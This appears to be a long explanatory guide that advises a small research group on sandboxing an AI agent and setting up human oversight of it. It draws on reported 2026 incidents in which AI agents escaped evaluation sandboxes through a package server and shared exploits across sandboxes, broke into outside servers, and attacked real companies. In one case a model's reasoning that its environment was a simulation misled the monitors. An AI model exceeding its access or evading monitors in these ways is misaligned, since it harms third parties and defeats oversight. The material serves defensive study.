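- **27 June:** An alert led staff to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the package server crashed, the security team found that agents had taken control of it. The team made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
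- **8 July:** Agents found another way out.
- **11 July:** Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.
- **19 July:** A new alert finally led OpenAI to stop the tests, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The alert on 27 June also shows that a warning achieves little if the person who receives it lets the run continue.

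Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause, a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, which involved six runs. All three took place in Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but because of the misunderstanding, they did.

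In one incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after further tests it concluded that the models had also discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited one transcript to make that evidence clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

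News Anyway reports a similar case at Meta, saying that its Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in a third party's service during an evaluation and that Meta also attributed this to a configuration error by Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places the underlying problem in the evaluation supply chain. A developer that sends a model to an outside tester depends on that tester's sandbox as much as on its own.

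On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access by design, so the network layer had not failed. Safety therefore depended on limiting what the model could do online.

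University groups may find the case of Kimi K3 more relevant, because anyone can download the model's weights and run it, even without ties to a large AI company. News Anyway reports that a security firm watched it get around a block on web traffic in a test sandbox to find answers that were freely available online. The model did not break into anyone else's system.

### What a clean record can prove

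Anthropic's first review gives a rough incident rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 19%

Counting the six affected runs instead of the three incidents raises the result to about 35%. Three incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs, which gives a 4% to 46% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs.

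The choice of runs to count matters even more. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it knew about. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But that search included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate is of little use for estimating the risk of a cybersecurity test. The higher rate probably overstates the risk for an agent that cleans measurements, since Anthropic had told its models to break into something.

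A small group can't easily establish a low rate from its own tests. Suppose the six researchers run their agent 1,000 times and see no escapes. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence, they solve:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.3%

At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 30 escapes. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the escape rate. To show that their rate was below Anthropic's 2.1 per 100,000, the researchers would need about 141,000 clean runs, which would take about eleven years at 50 runs per working day.

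All these calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs usually aren't. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from one testing firm, and four of the seven affected runs attacked the same company.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 test environments and runs each one 100 times. One has an open connection, which the agent uses in a fifth of its runs there. That makes 20 escapes in 10,000 runs, or 0.2%. If every run had an independent 0.2% chance of an escape, each environment would have an 18% chance of at least one. But the faulty environment is almost certain to have many, and the other 99 have no chance of any. The laboratory could therefore do a thousand clean runs in a sound environment and learn nothing about the faulty one.

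Agents can also make each other's escapes more likely, as they did at OpenAI by sharing what they had found. The risk was concentrated in tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A group that tests its sandbox only with easy tasks will probably get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the hard ones.

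### Checks before each set of runs

Direct checks are better evidence that a sandbox is closed than a long record without incidents. Since August, Anthropic has asked its outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model's own server. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this test run offline under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

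The six researchers could start with a short script that runs inside the sandbox and tries to:

- contact a public website and another computer on the university network
- read a file outside the working folder
- find a password or access key
- fill more disk space than the limit allows
- leave a file that the next run can read

Every attempt should fail, and each attempt to cross the boundary should appear in a log outside the sandbox. If an attempt to cross fails but isn't logged, the sandbox may be closed, but the monitoring isn't working. The group should repeat the test before each set of runs and after any change to the server, since a routine update can reopen a connection.

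**Every reachable service is part of the boundary.** The group should list everything the sandbox can contact, including package servers, shared storage and the model's own server, and then find out what each of those can contact. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach the internet through their package server. After the incident, OpenAI removed that server from its research sandboxes. The six researchers could install the packages they need in advance and then disconnect the network. Their agent could no longer try a new library without asking, but that seems a minor limitation for data cleaning.

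**The prompt should give instructions that stay true if the sandbox fails.** Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the second wording gives it a reason to treat real computers as part of an exercise. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. Both steps make the agent less likely to test the sandbox's boundary, but neither closes the sandbox.

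**Someone has to read the logs promptly.** Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and the two organisations it reached after its first review had not noticed the intrusions either. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Six researchers can't keep watch day and night, but they can limit runs to working hours and have software end a run at the first attempt to connect outside the sandbox. A sandbox without a network should produce no such attempts, so false alarms ought to be rare.

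Network records are also more trustworthy than the agent's own account. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them. The model had written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

### Who judges whether the sandbox is adequate

People who build a sandbox are poorly placed to judge it because they tend to check for the failures they already had in mind. An outside reviewer can find others, but only within the limits the developer sets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings from May and June, which are arguably better evidence of how OpenAI manages its sandboxes than the break-in is.

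Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. This is also a better model for a university group, even if the reviewer is a colleague from the computing department who has only an afternoon for the review. The reviewer should be able to choose what to look at.

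A review also needs a follow-up to check that the weaknesses it found have been fixed. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

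A safety case gives the reviewer something specific to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development.

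The July incident is a reason to make the safety case before training starts. OpenAI's agents first used the package server as a message board in May, during a training run, and training then rewarded some of their attempts to probe their surroundings, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour. That is close to requiring a safety case, though OpenAI was judging its own evidence.

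A safety case for the laboratory agent could fit on two pages. The main claim might be that no run can affect anything outside the sandbox. Supporting claims would cover each of the seven layers, with evidence such as the dated results of the escape script. The researchers should also state what would prove them wrong, such as a single unexplained outbound connection. If they cite 1,000 clean runs, they should include the 0.3% bound and explain why the runs may not be independent.

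A safety case can still become a formality if its readers want the project to go ahead. The university should give at least one person outside the group the authority to reject it.

### The pauses that followed

Both companies stopped some of their work after the incidents, and most of it has since resumed.

| Company | What it paused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All cybersecurity evaluations, from 23 July | Internal and external tests had resumed by 31 August |
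| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, from 20 July | Still disabled in the technical report of 26 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
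| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the length of the company's summer pause and the restart date of its largest run.

OpenAI's September pause followed another configuration error, which gave a research model limited internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes moving the company's training environments offline and using its strongest models to attack the new defences. Those models found new flaws and misconfigurations. Some of these let the models escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.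 OpenAI says it fixed what it found and that no route was both trivial to exploit and invisible to its monitors.

Eleven days is a short time for work on that scale. OpenAI may have fixed every flaw its agents found, but the exercise can't show how many flaws the agents missed.

### Ordinary mistakes, or a new kind of problem?

Some observers think these incidents were mostly ordinary security failures. The TechRadar article makes this case most directly, arguing that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. Its author rates OpenAI's network boundary at about 2 on the taxonomy's scale and its credential handling at 0 or 1, though he had only public information. He is the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor with an interest in better sandboxes.

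Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation well. The models used an open connection and basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly routine. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the server's developer did not know about, then shared them across sandboxes that were supposed to be separate, which goes beyond exploiting a careless setting. The October tests also support this view, because agents still found ways out after a company with enormous resources had rebuilt its defences.

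It is now hard to treat the problem as one company's bad luck. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* cautioned in the summer that two disclosures do not make an industry pattern, which was fair at the time. Since then, Meta and the UK institute have reported cases of their own, and OpenAI has had another.

The two views can be reconciled. Most of the faults were ordinary, but capable agents make ordinary faults more dangerous. Package servers with internet access are common, and a simple script would use one only to install packages, but an agent that works on an impossible task for 30 hours may try everything the server can do. A group could once have fixed configuration errors at the next routine review, but now it needs to find them before the agent starts.

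The right amount of effort therefore depends on the model and the task. For the laboratory agent, which uses a modest model to clean copies of old measurements, a virtual machine with no network access and a short time limit is probably enough. If the group switches to a much stronger model and gives it open-ended problems to work on overnight, the sandbox needs another review, even if its settings haven't changed.

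## Setting up human oversight

A closed sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to judge the work that leaves it. The six researchers' agent cleans copies of their measurements, and one of the researchers must eventually decide whether its script may run on the originals. Appointing someone to decide is much easier than making sure they can catch a bad script and stop it.

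### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat oversight as a way of reducing risk and ask when a person can reliably do that. They arrive at four conditions, and a person who lacks any one of them is not an effective overseer:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to see a risk coming and to choose an action that would avert it.
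- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer lacks causal power when they have only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections that their employer always ignores. An approval screen has the same flaw if the agent runs the command before the request appears.

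A reviewer can have epistemic access without perfect knowledge. In the laboratory, the reviewer needs to know which files a command will change and whether a backup exists, but not how the model's weights produce the command.

Self-control can fail through boredom as well as drunkenness or lack of sleep. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A more disciplined employee wouldn't solve the problem, because the job itself causes it. Failures of intention can be harder to notice, such as when a reviewer with a deadline would rather not find anything wrong.

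All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. A group has to set its own threshold, preferably before it knows how hard that threshold will be to meet.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into questions that a group can answer about a particular system. Does the overseer have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly? Does the overseer have the authority and skill to act, and is there an action that would work in the time left? For example, a script might delete a folder on line 400. If a reviewer never sees the script, the group could show it in full. If a reviewer sees the script but misses the line, the group could highlight deletions. If a reviewer reads the line but thinks the folder is temporary, the group could explain what each folder holds.

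Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, an approach that Markus Langer and others applied to AI oversight in 2024. The overseer looks for signs of trouble among many harmless details and intervenes once the evidence passes some threshold. A reviewer who lowers that threshold will stop more bad scripts, but also more good ones. Telling reviewers to "be more careful" mostly just lowers the threshold. Clearer information and better training are usually better because they can help reviewers miss fewer bad scripts and stop fewer good ones.

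### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal statement of these needs. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues match each one to their own conditions, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to the laboratory agent.

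| Item | The overseer must be able to | Condition | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Epistemic access | A list of its known errors, such as misread units |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Epistemic access, self-control | Practice on scripts with deliberate mistakes |
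| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | A list of every value that the script changed |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Untouched originals, and time to clean data by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Causal power, self-control | A stop command that works from outside the sandbox |

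Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14(5) applies only to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Sterz and colleagues find the five items a loose collection. They range from a very concrete stop button to a vague requirement to "understand the limitations". The list also omits the system's input, which matters in a laboratory because a data-cleaning script can look flawless even when it was run on the wrong month's file. It also has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, so a provider could satisfy all five items and still hand the system to a deployer whose reviewers earn a bonus for approving quickly.

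Like the other high-risk rules, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before the 2026 Omnibus amendments, these dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Article 14 does not cover exempt research, so the six researchers have no duty under it while their agent only cleans measurements for their own study. The five items are still a decent checklist for them.

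Mondaq reports that the European Commission, in its 2026 draft guidelines, takes the view that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use. If the university used the agent to rank job applicants, the ranking would be high-risk even if a manager approved every name. Splitting the work among several agents would not change this, because the draft treats linked systems that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. The Commission may still revise the draft.

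### Deciding which actions need approval

Checking everything an agent does can be an ineffective way to oversee it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

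The workshops were small and 15 seconds is a harsh limit, but Sterz and colleagues also suggest that overseers may understand more when they have fewer outputs to review. A group can choose what to review by asking whether each type of action can be undone and whether its effects stay inside the sandbox.

The group only needs to log an action that stays in the sandbox and is easy to undo. An action that leaves the sandbox or is hard to undo needs approval first. The group should forbid an action outright if nobody could have a good reason to approve it during the study, or if its reviewers aren't able to judge it, because their approval would be a guess that others could mistake for an informed decision.

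Software outside the agent should apply these rules when the agent acts. Darapaneni and colleagues call this "action control", as distinct from access control, which only governs what data an agent can reach. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a file but not to email it. Fixed rules also remove the need for the agent to identify which of its own actions are serious, which Microsoft's Fara-7B has to do.

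However, fixed rules create predictable blind spots. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports OpenAI's observation that a model working over long periods can learn which actions an approval system doesn't check. Someone should therefore read a random sample of the logged actions, so that no type of action is certain to go unread. This also helps with what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, looking for patterns across many tasks rather than judging a single output. For example, dropping an odd reading in one script may be fine, but doing so in forty scripts could bias a whole study.

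### Choosing the reviewers

The person who knows the data best often also wants the result most, which gives them a conflict of interest as a reviewer. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in recruitment, where a manager has to find the best candidates and also make sure that the AI's shortlist is fair. If the manager can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, they have a reason not to correct it. In the laboratory, the reviewer should be someone who can read the script but isn't waiting for that batch of data.

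Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs through. The laboratory could require a one-sentence explanation for every decision, so that approving an output takes as much effort as overriding it.

People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice evidence that fits it, so a reviewer could read the script and write down what it will change before opening the agent's summary. Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it makes them think first, and the group may have to accept this.

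Reviewers also need to keep the skill that qualified them. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. If the agent cleans all the data for two years, a new doctoral student may never learn to recognize a faulty sensor. Each reviewer could clean one batch a month by hand, which would take perhaps an afternoon.

A second reviewer helps less than most people expect. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad script in five. If they judge independently, both will miss it one time in 25. If the second signs because the first has signed, the pair still misses one in five and takes twice the time. Two reviewers make sense for rare, irreversible actions, provided neither sees the other's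 decision before making their own.

### When nobody answers

For most research, the safe default is to refuse any request that goes unanswered. The agent waits, and if no one has answered by the end of the working day, the request expires and the run stops. If silence counted as consent, the person would only be on the loop, and the agent could go ahead without review whenever everyone was away, for example at a conference.

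The default needs more thought when stopping is dangerous, which it isn't for data cleaning. One of the systems that Gaube and colleagues studied delivers insulin automatically, and a patient could be harmed if it shut down because a nurse hadn't replied. The stop procedure in Article 14 must halt a system "in a safe state", which for such a device might mean a fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance.

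### Cutting 200 requests to 12

At 200 requests a day, a single reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose that the group sorts a typical day's requests as follows:

| Request | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read copied files, or write and test code on them | 150 | Log only |
| Install software, change the logs or alter its own permissions | 14 | Refuse automatically |
| Take a script out of the sandbox, run it on the originals, save the result | 36 | Approval |

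The 36 requests cover three steps for each of 12 finished scripts, so the group can combine them into 12 reviews. At five minutes each, these take an hour. The reviewer also reads ten randomly chosen logged actions for two minutes each, which brings the total to 80 minutes a day. If the six researchers take turns, each reviews roughly once a week. Replacing the original measurements with cleaned ones, which happens only when a study ends, requires two reviewers.

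With the shorter list, the group gives up reviewing the 150 logged actions before they happen, so it depends on the sandbox for safety. If the sandbox is closed, the worst result is a spoiled copy and a wasted afternoon, but if it has a gap, most of the actions that could get through it will happen before anyone checks them.

The random sample recovers little of that loss. Sampling is a reasonable way to find recurring faults, but it is likely to miss an isolated one. If one of the 150 actions is bad, the chance that it is among the ten sampled is 10/150, or about 7%. If the same fault appears in 15 of the 150, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 66%, assuming the reviewer recognises it.

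Combining three steps into one decision means the reviewer can no longer look at the result before the agent saves it. The group also no longer sees how the agent arrived at a script. The agent might try nine ways of removing outliers on the copies and submit the one that gives the neatest graph, and the reviewer would see only a sensible script. Asking the agent to list its rejected attempts would help, but the log is a more reliable record.

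### Green's objection to oversight rules

Human oversight can do harm if it makes people trust a system they should have rejected. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued this in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues both take up his argument.

Policies often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring human oversight, but Green argues that there is little evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably. They accept wrong outputs, override correct ones, and do not consistently improve with training or with displays of the system's confidence. If so, the requirement offers little protection, yet it allows an agency to adopt a flawed system and point to the person overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of control. Citing M. C. Elish, they add that designers or organisations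 can make overseers scapegoats for a failure.

Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to outperform their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

This could happen in a laboratory. The group might tell the university that a person approves every action, and the university might ask no further questions. In the original arrangement, a doctoral student working through 200 requests could approve a script that ruins a year of data. The log would show the student's name and the time of the approval, but not that the student had only 2.4 minutes to review the request.

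Sterz and colleagues accept much of this but think abandoning oversight would be a mistake. In some studies, human operators did catch a machine's errors. Other researchers have had success with having the machine propose a small set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person choose only when the set has more than one. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose from all the answers.

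The first three conditions in their definition together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for it. The student with 2.4 minutes has a good defence under this definition. A court or disciplinary panel might not accept it, since Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account as a legal definition.

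Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions, which would have to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so. This seems the best answer to his objection because it distinguishes effective oversight from merely naming an overseer on a form. But it depends on whether anyone can produce the evidence. Gaube and colleagues doubt that standard evaluation methods are enough, and note that regulators' criteria are hard to turn into tests. Producing the evidence is easier for a small group with one agent and one kind of task. The group can mix deliberately faulty scripts with real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. If they miss too many, the group should narrow what the agent may do, regardless of who is assigned to review its work.

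### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require the largest AI companies to have causal power over their systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

A draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer others access to an AI system through a hosted service or similar means. It applies only if the computing power used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Anyone who operates or supplies such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. A university laboratory would fall outside the bill on several of these grounds.

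Covered companies would need to be able to stop the system from producing outputs, cut off individual users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after finding that such an incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

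The draft bill allows the order only after an incident, whereas the announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor.

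All of these must happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached someone else's servers. The bill oddly leaves this in doubt, even though the breach was already public when Lieu and Moran introduced it.

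US officials have already restricted models without such a law. According to AI Central, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to suspend worldwide access to two Anthropic models, and the White House limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners for twelve days. The bill's sponsors call export law an awkward tool for this, which is fair, since it mainly governs what crosses a border.

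Critics doubt that the government would use the new power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could act fast enough to stop a computer intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Green raises a similar concern to this second one, but would ask for evidence that the safeguard works, while Thierer would prefer no mandate.

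The bill would do little to meet the other three conditions. OpenAI could have stopped its July tests at any time, and the people who saw the early warnings decided not to. A duty to keep a working off switch would not have changed that decision, although the reporting rule might make companies examine their alerts more carefully.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. After that, he or another member would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be part of the House Democratic leadership in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

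Even if it passes, the switch will work only on systems that a company runs itself, not on copies of the weights elsewhere.

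## Measuring whether human reviewers catch dangerous actions

The most direct way to provide the evidence Green asks for is to measure the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that people approving the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, refused 13.6% of dangerous requests.

### How to test a reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "canary" for a known dangerous request planted among real ones. A canary must be unable to run even if the reviewer approves it. In the invented laboratory, the software that enforces approvals could keep a list of planted scripts and discard them whatever the reviewer decides. The group should test this with a harmless script first.

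The test should produce three figures:

- the catch rate, or the share of planted requests that reviewers refuse
- the false-alarm rate, or the share of harmless requests that they refuse
- the change in both rates between the start and end of a session

The false-alarm rate matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and is useless.

A small group will get only a rough estimate of its catch rate. If the six researchers add one faulty script a day to the 12 they review, they will have 20 results after four weeks. If they catch 15 of the 20, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. Even if they catch all 20, they can be confident only that the true rate is above about 86%.

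*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a related rule for experts who check an AI system's answers. The number of checks they need grows with the inverse square of the margin between the actual quality and the required standard. By the same reasoning, if a group's reviewers exceed its minimum catch rate by half as much, the group needs about four times as many planted scripts.

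One faulty script in 13 is also probably far more than the agent produces by itself, and reviewers who expect mistakes may look harder for them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this pattern in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either every line of a draft or none. It switched from none to all when the error rate stated in its instructions was between 2% and 5%. People are unlikely to be so all-or-nothing, but a catch rate measured with frequent planted errors is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work.

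Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge staff. The laboratory could avoid most of this problem by reporting one rate for all six researchers. Individual rates would mean very little anyway, because each researcher would get only about three planted scripts.

### Anthropic's approval study

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In its newer auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block most of these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two approaches.

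Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

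Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This is limited evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The swapped prompts are much better evidence because Anthropic knew the right answer to each one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not accept everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

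Some users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

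The study has several limits. Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, and it had reached its conclusion before it published the data. In an on-stage interview with the software blogger Simon Willison the month before, an Anthropic employee said that the main risks in auto mode were far lower than with the average human reviewer.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully or be in more of a hurry. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless commands each would have stopped. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who approve requests quickly, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

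Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The classifier did better in both comparisons, and a gap as large as 13.6% against 89% would probably remain in a better experiment, even if the exact figures changed.

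### What the human adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

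If either the human reviewer or the classifier can stop a command, they stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so the human adds about half a percentage point.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. At their catch rate for dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16. Some commands may look harmless to people and software alike. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, and these testers seem to have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

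The result also depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose the classifier sends every command it blocks to a person, who can release it. If people made the same decisions as these testers, they would release 800 of the 937, and the classifier and the person together would stop only 137 commands, or 13%. People might look harder at something a classifier had already flagged, but a second 2026 experiment gives little reason to count on it.

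*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one version, a model allowed routine actions and sent the rest to the participant for approval. The model sent all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Participants who reviewed every action without a model's screening approved the unrequested ones 40% of the time. Most of these actions were mild, and some participants may have welcomed the lounge pass, so the result does not show how people would treat a clearly dangerous command.

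*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, covering 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Those experiments mostly predate today's agents and are weak evidence about any particular approval screen. But the lounge passes and the 800 commands fit the same pattern, in which the person discards what the machine got right.

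### Twenty thousand approvals

Suppose the six researchers had kept their original arrangement, in which a person approves each of the agent's 200 daily requests. Over 100 working days, the agent would make 20,000 requests. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, 20 of them would be dangerous.

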